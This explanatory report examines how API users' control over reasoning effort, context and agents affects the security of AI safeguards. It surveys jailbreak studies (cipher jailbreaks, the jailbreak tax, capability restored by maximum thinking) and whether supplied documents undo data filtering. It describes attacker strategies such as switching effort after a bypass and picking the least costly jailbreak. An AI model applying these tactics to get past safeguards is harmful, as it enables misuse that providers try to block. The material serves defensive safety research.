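# How user control over inference compute changes the security of AI safeguards

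## What users of an AI model can control, and what protects it from misuse

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing that a trained AI model uses to answer a request, as opposed to the computing used to train it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes very roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter that the model applies to it, plus some more when the input is long. The amount of computing therefore depends mostly on how many tokens the model processes. A one-line answer might take fifty tokens. A model that works through a hard problem before answering can use tens of thousands, and one that runs programs and reads the results for an afternoon can use millions.

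Users of commercial models control much of the computing used to answer their requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Each request includes settings for how long the model may reason and how much it may write. These companies also build safeguards, which are measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, for instance with a weapon or a cyberattack. Extra computing tends to make a model better at whatever the user asks, including harmful requests, so it might restore capability that a safeguard removed. But it also gives the model more opportunity to recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

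In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, and published a chart showing that its score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose with the computing used per question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a rough estimate from the research group Epoch AI that ten times more inference compute on a task helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more compute in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often flatten after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. They are largest on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

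Users can also concentrate inference compute on the problems they choose, which nobody can do with training compute. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one. Most businesses care about the cost of a million ordinary requests, but a person who wants information for a chemical or biological weapon wants only a few answers and can afford to pay a great deal for each. Ord makes this argument about someone who has stolen a model, but it seems to apply equally to a paying customer.

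### The controls

The most direct control is reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. All three companies now offer it as a short list of named levels.

| | Anthropic's *Effort* | OpenAI | Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; each model supports some of them | low, medium, high, xhigh on Gemini 4 Neon; Gemini 4 Carbon stops at high |
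| Default | high on most models; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | varies; medium on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | high on Gemini 4 Neon |
| Models with no "off" setting | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |

These levels control the amount of reasoning only loosely. Google used to let users set a numerical budget, which on Gemini 2.5 Pro could be between 128 and 32,768 reasoning tokens, according to Google's *Thinking*, though this was a soft limit. Gemini 4 Neon returns an error if a user tries to set one. Anthropic calls its setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a Claude model on low effort will still reason about a sufficiently hard problem, only less. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides how much to reason on each request, and the user only influences that decision. The same level can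 also mean different things in different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it reports that Claude Fable 5 on its lower settings often beats earlier models on xhigh. Saying that a security test was run "at high effort" therefore only loosely specifies the conditions of the test.

On several of the strongest current models, users can turn reasoning down but not off. This matters for security because, if reasoning helps a model spot misuse, an attacker would want to disable it. Smaller and older models are more permissive. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, lets users disable reasoning at high effort or below. Raising effort brings smaller gains at the highest settings, at least for ordinary work. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability gain by "high", and that "max" often adds little over "xhigh". OpenAI also sells a "pro"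 mode, which puts more model work into each answer and which users can combine with any effort level.

A separate setting caps the total output, including both the reasoning and the visible answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes it as a hard cutoff that the servers enforce and that, unlike the effort setting, doesn't change how much the model tries to reason. A user who sets the cap too low gets a truncated answer, or pays for reasoning and receives no answer. OpenAI suggests that new users leave at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined.

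Context length is the amount of text the model processes at once, including instructions, earlier conversation and any documents the user pastes in. The user chooses how much text to include, up to a limit the provider sets. For Gemini 4 Neon, Google sets the limit at 1,048,576 tokens for input and output combined, or roughly 700,000 English words. A single response is limited to 65,536 tokens, but the user can have the model continue until it reaches the overall limit.

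Users can sample a model many times without any special setting. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so a user who sends the same request a hundred times gets a hundred somewhat different answers and can keep the best. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature and two related parameters that adjust this randomness, but anyone can still send a request again. Google also charges half price for requests that can wait up to about a day.

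Users can also switch on tools that let Gemini 4 Neon search the web, run code and operate a computer. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. Customers can write their own scaffold or rent one. Since May 2026, Google has offered ready-made agents that run in isolated machines on its servers.

An agent's total consumption depends on its token budget, the most text it may read and write on a task. Anthropic recommends xhigh effort for jobs of more than thirty minutes with budgets in the millions of tokens. Effort also affects an agent's tool use, since Claude models make fewer and terser tool calls at lower levels. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit on a whole run, where the model sees a countdown and tries to finish in time. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) shows developers how to enforce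 a dollar cap on an agent session, since an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost". The customer sets that cap and can raise or remove it at any time, so it protects the customer from unexpected bills but doesn't restrain one who is willing to spend more.

### The safeguards

Refusal training is the safeguard that most users have encountered. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer uses examples and feedback to train it to decline dangerous requests. This training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and changes only whether the model reveals it in response to a given request. A user can therefore try to get at that knowledge with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. For example, the user might disguise the purpose of the request or hide its wording in a code (a cipher jailbreak).

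Classifiers are a second barrier, in addition to the model's own refusals. A classifier is a separate model, or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity, that checks whether inputs or outputs are harmful and can block them. An attacker who gets the model to comply still has to get the answer past the classifier. Running the classifier takes some additional compute, which the provider pays for. Providers also monitor accounts over time. OpenAI asks applications that serve individual users to attach a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each user to their requests. Google introduced the same kind of identifier in November 2026 so that it can trace violations to one end user without taking action against the whole project through which that user accessed the model.

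Developers can also act earlier, by removing dangerous knowledge from the model. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns about it. Some developers instead try to train the knowledge out afterwards, which is called unlearning. With either method, a model that complies with a dangerous request can offer little help unless it can work out the missing knowledge or the user supplies it.

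No API setting undoes refusal training or restores knowledge that the developer removed. But customers can adjust some filters. For example, Google's Gemini API lets them relax or switch off filters for categories such as harassment and dangerous content. Providers also vary the protection by customer. Google sells versions of Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon for defensive cybersecurity work, with "cyber-permissive" in their technical names, but only to organisations it has approved. An attacker who gained approval would presumably find these versions easier to misuse than the ordinary model, which they would have to trick.

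### The attacker

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. When users control inference compute, the relevant attacker is an API customer who does not have the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. This customer can write any input, choose any setting the provider exposes, repeat requests for as long as their money and account last, and process the answers with other software. They cannot edit the weights or turn off a classifier that the provider keeps on. They also mostly cannot read the reasoning chain, since OpenAI does not return its text and Google returns an encrypted version with an optional summary.

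Two related cases differ from user control over inference compute. The first is fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own examples. Providers allow this for some models, such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, but it uses training compute and changes the model. The second is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to override the user's request. In that case the user is the victim and chooses the reasoning effort, which the attacker cannot change.

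Anyone who downloads a model's open weights has full control over it. No provider can run a classifier or cap the output, and the user can train the model to stop refusing requests. The remaining protections are any filtering of the training data by the developer and the cost of the hardware, which Ord expects to deter large-scale use more than use for a few high-value tasks.

### Getting past the safeguard, and what the attacker gets

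Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, or the share of requests that produce it within a set number of attempts. If graders score the answers leniently, a success may mean little more than that the model stopped refusing. The answer may still be useless if, for example, a recipe has a wrong step or an exploit does not run. The jailbreak itself may be partly responsible, because disguising a request can make the answer worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax.

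It is cleaner to keep two quantities apart and multiply them:

useful yield = P(bypass) × capability after bypass

P(bypass) is the chance that one attempt gets past the refusals and the classifiers. Capability after bypass is the chance that the resulting help works, given that the attempt got through. Their product is the chance that an attempt produces help that works. Refusal training and classifiers lower the first factor, and removing knowledge from the model lowers the second. Both factors depend on inference compute, but they need not move in the same direction as it changes.

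Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts at low reasoning effort and 10% at high effort, because the model recognizes more disguised requests when it reasons longer. Once it has stopped refusing, the model completes a hard task 10% of the time at low effort and 40% at high effort. The attacker's overall success rate then doubles from 2% (0.20 × 0.10) to 4% (0.10 × 0.40), even though the model refuses more often. On an easier task, where the completion rate rises from 80% to 95%, the overall success rate falls from 16% to 9.5%, so higher effort makes the model safer for that task.

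More computing raises the yield only if capability grows by a larger factor than the chance of bypass shrinks. In the example, the chance of bypass halves, so capability has to more than double, which is impossible on a task the model already completes more than half the time. Extra reasoning is therefore most likely to favour the attacker on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Those are probably also the tasks to worry about, since help with easier tasks is easier to find elsewhere.

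If longer reasoning made the model easier to fool, both factors would rise and there would be no trade-off. The formula also covers only one attempt at one setting, while users can retry and change settings. On some platforms, Anthropic lets users of Claude Fable 5.2 switch effort level between messages. A bypass at low effort followed by work at high effort would put the hard task at 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, twice the figure for high effort throughout. This assumes the bypass survives the switch, which it may well not, because a model that reasons longer on the second message has another chance to detect the misuse.

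## How much capability a jailbreak costs, and how much extra reasoning restores

Under many jailbreaks, a model has to read a disguised request, and sometimes it has to write its answer in disguise too. To measure the resulting jailbreak tax, researchers give a model questions with known answers, once plainly and once through the jailbreak, and compare the scores. The usual measure is

relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

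If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly when asked plainly and 60% through a jailbreak, its relative degradation is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. For a model that starts at 50%, the same drop of 20 percentage points would be a relative degradation of 40%. Relative degradation lowers capability after bypass in the formula for useful yield.

### Early measurements

Early jailbreak studies mostly missed this loss of capability because they only checked whether the model had refused. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and got generally empty or incoherent answers. They paid five people to rate 1,361 model answers to forbidden questions, most of them asked through one of 17 jailbreaks. An automated grader that only searched for refusal phrases overrated these answers by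 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of that gap came from the jailbreaks themselves. Souly and colleagues tested them on a model that was already willing to answer anything, so refusals could not explain a drop in quality. They also tested them on ordinary general-knowledge questions. The answers got worse in both cases.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the effect and measured it more rigorously. The effect had been hard to measure because few people can judge a set of bomb instructions, and nobody outside the developer can see what the model would have written without its safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They used system prompts or fine-tuning to make Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions, attacked those refusals with eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers against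 the answer key. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve alarming subjects, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse.

Jailbreaks varied widely in how much they reduced a model's accuracy. On grade-school mathematics with Llama 3.1 70B, the most damaging one removed about 91% of the model's accuracy, while others removed almost none. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks drew an answer more than 99% of the time but reduced accuracy by up to 26%. The refusal training itself had not damaged the models, since countermanding the instruction to refuse restored their full accuracy.

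Nikolić and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that most attacks reduced accuracy by similarly large amounts at all three sizes. They found no clear link between the loss and the difficulty of the questions. The most damaging attack cut accuracy by more than 80% on the hardest competition problems, but it did at least as much damage on grade-school ones. A developer reading these results in 2025 could reasonably have hoped that many attackers who got through would end up with a badly impaired model, and that this would remain true as models improved.

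### The tests on Claude models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested five models from Anthropic, where they work, ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which were ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced outsiders whom Anthropic and government institutes had enlisted to break deployed safeguards, whereas earlier work had mostly relied on attacks from academic papers.

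The questions were all harmless and came from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. WMDP Bio tests knowledge that is related to biological weapons but is not itself dangerous. VCT Text is the text-only part of a virology test, ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and CloningScenarios contains long, multi-step problems in molecular cloning.

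For every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompting styles, ranging from a request for a bare answer to a request for long step-by-step reasoning. They kept the best score to imitate an attacker who tunes the prompt to the model, and did the same for the plain questions. Tuning mattered, because no style was best in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for a bare answer, while the strongest models did best when the prompt led them through extra steps.

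Zhu and colleagues computed accuracy over all the questions, counting refusals as wrong answers, whereas Nikolić and colleagues (2025) included only the questions that the model answered. If the Claude models refused some of the disguised questions, the losses that Zhu and colleagues published overstate the damage to the models' ability.

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Average losses calculated from the published accuracies were about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it ran with maximum thinking (Anthropic's word for the reasoning a model does before it answers).

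A jailbreak can be thought of as setting the attacker back about one or two steps in the model range. Under jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat the plain Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark, and it scored either above the plain Opus 4.5 or within five points of it. An attacker willing to wait for the next model or two can therefore recover most of the lost capability.

### Why stronger models lose less

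A model must decode a question written in cipher before it can answer it. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the task (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The results for non-cipher jailbreaks, which require little or no decoding, also fit this explanation. The capability loss they caused dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and mostly stayed in single digits after that. The loss from the harder ciphers fell more gradually, and a handful remained difficult for every model.

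Models from other companies also tend to decode better when they reason at length. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,358 harmless messages written in nine ciphers, with three worked examples each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, decoded 25.9% of the messages exactly, compared with 9.9% for V3. The thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded 13.5%, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary version. Long reasoning isn't the only thing that helps, since the best score, 45.1%, came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 came second with 40.6%.

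Jailbreaks that add more text also tend to degrade the model's performance more. Across the 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of added input tokens and the relative degradation (a value of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly). The relationship held among the ciphers alone (0.59) and among the non-cipher jailbreaks alone (0.72), so it is not just a result of ciphers being both long and hard. They also tested whether strange-looking text explained the degradation, but found no significant relationship with how unpredictable the input was to Sonnet 4.5. The degradation seems to come from the amount of material the model has to work through, although the number of added tokens is only a proxy for a jailbreak's complexity.

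Finally, the loss depends on how much reasoning the task needs. Zhu and colleagues estimated this by asking the questions without a jailbreak and comparing each model's score when it answered immediately with its score under the best style of prompting. The average difference was about 1 point on WMDP Bio, where a model mostly either knows the answer or doesn't, and about 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The mean loss under jailbreaks was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between reasoning demand and loss was 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 it was only 0.30, probably because that model often failed to decode the question, so its losses were large on every task.

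This pattern is suggestive at best, because the five benchmarks differ in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues think that handling the disguise and solving the problem may compete for the same capacity, and that small mistakes then build up over many steps, but they did not test this directly. In their preliminary experiment with a jailbroken model working as an agent, the losses were much larger, which is consistent with this explanation.

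Extra thinking seems to weaken the link between a benchmark's reasoning demand and the accuracy lost to a jailbreak. When Opus 4.6 runs with maximum thinking, the rank correlation calculated from the published accuracies is 0.60 instead of 0.90, mainly because the loss on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the greatest reasoning demand, mostly disappears.

Bigger Llama models probably showed no such improvement partly because of the kind of attack used on them. The jailbreaks that reduced capability most in the 2025 tests were non-cipher jailbreaks that reworded the question. If the rewording drops or blurs a detail, the target model can't recover it, however capable it is. All 28 jailbreaks used on Claude apply a fixed transformation, so a capable enough model can recover the original question. The Llama models also differed mainly in size, and none of them had the training in long reasoning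 that newer models receive. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require running both sets of jailbreaks on the same models.

### What maximum thinking restores

Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's published results in the standard set-up, so Zhu and colleagues ran it again with maximum thinking. This allows a somewhat incidental comparison of two effort settings for the same model under the same jailbreaks, which is close to the choice an API customer has. The accuracies below are theirs, and the losses come from the formula.

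| Benchmark | No thinking: plain | No thinking: jailbroken | Loss | Maximum thinking: plain | Maximum thinking: jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 85.9 | 70.9 | 17.5% | 92.4 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 88.7 | 83.5 | 5.9% | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT Text | 70.8 | 62.4 | 11.9% | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 67.6 | 64.6 | 4.4% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 75.8 | 62.7 | 17.3% | 97.0 | 73.2 | 24.5% |
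| Mean | 77.8 | 68.8 | 11.4% | 83.6 | 76.5 | 7.7% |

With thinking off, jailbreaks lower the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 85.9% to 70.9%. With maximum thinking, the jailbroken model scores 87.3%. An attacker who turns thinking up to the maximum therefore gets slightly better performance than an honest customer who leaves it off.

That holds only for GPQA Diamond. On the other four benchmarks, the jailbroken model with maximum thinking scores 0.9 to 3.4 points lower than the plain model without thinking. On average, jailbreaks lower the accuracy of the model without thinking by about 9 points, and maximum thinking restores nearly 8 of them.

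Thinking can help the attacker both by making the model better at answering the questions and by helping it handle the disguise. On GPQA Diamond, maximum thinking raises accuracy by 6.5 points without the jailbreak and by 16.4 points with it. About 10 of those 16.4 points must therefore come from handling the disguise better.

On CloningScenarios, by contrast, the relative loss from jailbreaking grows with thinking, from 17% to about 25%. Accuracy under jailbreaks rises from 62.7% to 73.2%, but accuracy without a jailbreak rises twice as much, from 75.8% to 97.0%. A developer who looked only at the relative loss would conclude that thinking had made jailbreaks more damaging to the attacker, when in fact the attacker was getting more answers right. Accuracy under the jailbreak is therefore a better measure of the danger.

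Length may explain why the disguise still reduced performance so much on this benchmark. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a CloningScenarios question, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues also capped each response at 16,384 output tokens, which may have left the model too few tokens to decipher such long inputs and then solve the problem. An attacker with a higher limit might lose less performance.

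Another concern is that CloningScenarios is very small. Its published scores are consistent with a test of 33 questions, on which thinking raised the plain model's score from 25 right answers to 32. Without this benchmark, thinking reduces the mean loss from 9.9% to 3.5%, a much larger improvement than the drop from 11.4% to 7.7% when it is included.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, maximum thinking multiplies the jailbroken model's accuracy by about 1.11 (76.5 ÷ 68.8). If it also reduced the chance of bypass by more than a tenth, an attacker would be less likely to get a correct answer from a single attempt. On GPQA Diamond, the multiplier is 1.23, so the chance of bypass would have to fall by more than about 19%. These reductions are small, so whether maximum thinking helps or hurts an attacker in a single attempt depends heavily on how reasoning affects refusals.

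However, multiple-choice scores make that multiplier look smaller than it is. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the GPQA Diamond questions right, since each has four options. After the standard correction for guessing, the jailbroken model solves about 61% of the questions without thinking and 83% with it. That is a multiplier of 1.36, and the chance of bypass would have to fall by about 26% to cancel it. The corrected figure is probably the better guide to real tasks, which don't come with options to choose from.

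### Problems with the inference

Opus 4.6 still reasoned with thinking turned off, because most of the ten prompting styles asked it to reason in its visible answer. On plain GPQA Diamond questions, it scored 56.1% when it had to answer immediately, 85.9% with the best prompting style, and 92.4% when maximum thinking was added. Most of the benefit of reasoning came from visible reasoning that any customer can ask for. The table measures the smaller gain from adding maximum thinking, which is all a provider would remove by taking that setting away.

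The comparison also covers only one model, Opus 4.6, which is no longer among Anthropic's strongest. Its successors, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, don't let users turn thinking off, so the relevant comparison for them is between low and maximum effort, which Zhu and colleagues did not make.

Zhu and colleagues assume that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, but a model may treat the two differently even after it has stopped refusing. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers from an earlier experiment in which models had chosen to give harmful-looking answers with deliberate errors. Five common ways of grading jailbreaks, including one designed by Souly and colleagues, counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successes. If a model gives real attackers such answers, they lose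 more capability than any test on harmless biology questions could detect.

Wu and colleagues also rechecked answers that earlier benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. They looked up each step on the web and checked that the order of steps was workable. On three of four benchmarks, they reclassified between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes as invalid. Answers to real harmful requests therefore fail in ways that a multiple-choice score doesn't measure. These percentages don't measure the jailbreak tax, though, because a model may not know the right answer however it is asked.

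Zhu and colleagues also made the task easier for the jailbroken models by giving the answer options in plain text, even when a cipher hid the question. A model that decoded only half the question could use the options to guess the rest. An attacker with a truly harmful question would have no such list, and would not want to send one in plain text past a classifier. Ciphers may therefore reduce a model's capability more than the table shows.

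Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current safeguards. Zhu and colleagues used each one to send 25 harmful biology requests to the three models that Anthropic protects with its strongest classifiers, and most jailbreaks got almost nothing past the classifiers. Some complex ciphers evaded them between 52% and 92% of the time, but these ciphers reduced the model's capability by about a third, so the jailbreak tax still provided some protection.

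Newer models may also refuse encoded text outright. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every problem in the encoded subset of *Relay-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of chained reasoning problems, although the problems were harmless. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models resisted every attack in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, and a low jailbreak tax does not help an attacker who has almost no chance of bypassing a model's safeguards.

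Developers still can't rely on the jailbreak tax, because an attacker will pick whichever jailbreak gets through with the least loss of capability, rather than the average of 28. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested.

Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They say a risk assessment should assume that a jailbroken model is as capable as the original unless tests on that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task show otherwise. This advice is better supported than the comparison of effort settings, because one effective jailbreak that leaves capability largely intact is enough to refute the argument that jailbroken models are too impaired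 to be dangerous. A general claim about how much capability thinking restores would need evidence from many more models and settings.

### Other models and intermediate effort

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on another company's models, or on Claude at low, medium or high effort. Zhu and colleagues expect the general trends to hold elsewhere. The best evidence so far comes from studies of ordinary questions, without jailbreaks, at several effort levels.

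The closest parallel is *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still gets a logic problem right after a rewording that doesn't change the answer. Low reasoning effort raised accuracy by about 21 points over no reasoning. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on all but the largest problems. If jailbroken models behave similarly, an attacker would get most of the benefit from a small amount of reasoning, and a cap that blocked only the highest settings would achieve little.

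On the largest problems, GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern as Opus 4.6 on CloningScenarios. At low effort it solved 64.5% of the original problems and 53.0% of the reworded ones, a relative loss of 18%. At high effort it solved 94.0% and 65.0%, a relative loss of 31%. More reasoning improved both scores, but helped much more with the original wording. The two results come from different companies' models and quite different tasks, so the CloningScenarios result is less likely to be due only to chance in a small test.

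Accuracy does not always rise with effort. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct a sequence of six events from physical observations. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 59.5% of the sequences right at low effort, 67.0% at medium and 74.0% at high. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 15.5% to 21.5% and then fell to 8.0%, even though it wrote only about 9% more reasoning at high effort than at medium.

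Thinking also helps unevenly on tasks that involve handling individual characters, as much of decoding a cipher does. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on such tasks. The models correctly counted the letters in words split into six or more tokens 46% of the time without thinking and 75% with it, although the models tested with and without thinking were not exactly the same. But thinking lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%.

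An attacker can learn which setting is best by trying each effort level on harmless questions with known answers, which are easy to find. For a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most useful setting for misuse might well be medium, in which case a developer who tested jailbreaks only at the highest effort would underestimate what the model can do.

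## Whether search and supplied documents restore knowledge removed in training

Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject, so that even a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact gives an attacker little. But an API customer can supply the missing material by pasting documents into the prompt or letting the model search for them, and can then pay for as much reasoning about it as the provider allows.

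### How filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without material related to biological threats. They used the papers and questions behind WMDP Bio, one of the benchmarks in the jailbreak tests on Claude, as a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

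The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. This check takes little compute because it only looks up words. In one test it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so a small text classifier then reads each flagged document and estimates how likely it is to be on the target subject. The developer discards those that score above a threshold. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

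O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a mix with more scientific text. They kept the architecture and the amount of text the same, so any large difference in scores should come from the filtering. They tested both filtering stages together and the word list alone, which discards more text.

| Training data | Filtered subject: multiple choice | Filtered subject: cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
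|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, plus the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on both tests of the filtered subject. The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The cloze version never shows the model the options side by side, and counts the option the model rates most probable as its answer.

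After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 24% on the multiple-choice test and the filtered models scored 12% to 14%. On the cloze version, the unfiltered model scored about 15% and the filtered models scored almost zero. The filtered models' remaining score on the multiple-choice test may come from ruling out implausible options. However, even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 89% on WMDP Bio. A filter would have to keep much more knowledge out of a model that capable.

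A low score could also mean that the knowledge is still in the model but hard to reach, in which case a clever prompt or longer reasoning might bring it out. Retraining is a good test because hidden knowledge tends to come back quickly. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the removed subject, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards, added after training, within a few hundred steps.

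This retraining took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the main obstacle for someone who has the weights is probably finding good papers to train on. Most API customers can't retrain a model this way, and the result suggests that the knowledge is really missing and that they would recover little of it through extra reasoning.

### With the answer in the prompt

The filtered models did much better when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test both closed-book, without the abstract, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

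The filtered models scored close to chance when tested closed-book but nearly matched the unfiltered model when tested open-book, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the study. O'Brien and colleagues published these results as a bar chart without exact figures. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine the supplied text with its own knowledge.

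An abstract is only a few hundred tokens long, so an attacker who already has the right document can put it in the prompt and get around the filter with almost no extra compute, at least for simple questions, whatever the reasoning setting. Most of the compute would go into finding the document. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to a search "with perfect retrieval", in which nothing misleading or contradictory turns up. A real search has to pick out the right paper from many wrong ones, and a model trained without the subject's vocabulary may write poor queries or fail to recognise a good result. More searching and reading would presumably help, but the study didn't measure this.

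The test also covers only the easiest use of a document, looking up a fact stated in it. Combining a dozen papers that disagree on details into a working procedure takes judgement, which a filtered model might lack even with all twelve papers in its context.

O'Brien and colleagues found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity on text about the target subject and tries to leave other activity alone. Adding it to filtered models made them do much worse on the open-book test, even though the prompt contained the answer. When circuit breaking was used alone, retraining the model on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to undo it. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who first retrained the model on the removed subject and then supplied the abstract, but that attack requires the weights or a fine-tuning service that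 accepts such data. Filtering and circuit breaking together look considerably stronger against a customer who can only write prompts.

Circuit breaking would presumably also hinder a legitimate researcher who pastes in a paper and asks for help with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead use the open-book result by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted customers only.

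They also point out that someone who can find the right papers by searching could read them directly, so the model may add little. That seems right when the attacker only needs to look up a fact. But the model could help more if the attacker can find the papers but can't understand them, since models are good at explaining difficult papers.

Even so, filtering may make this attacker easier to catch. An unfiltered model can give dangerous details that appear nowhere in its input. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply those details or have the model fetch them, so a classifier that reads the input may spot them. An attacker could hide the documents in a cipher, but jailbreaks that add a lot of text tend to reduce the model's capability the most.

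### Finer ways to remove knowledge

Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text and misses unwanted sentences in documents on other subjects. Models can learn from those sentences. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. In one version, the model still reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank replaces them.

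Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve knowledge of biology. They calculated that an unfiltered model would predict medical text as poorly as their largest filtered models if it were trained with about 30 times less compute, for document filtering, or more than 7,000 times less, for token filtering. The token-filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

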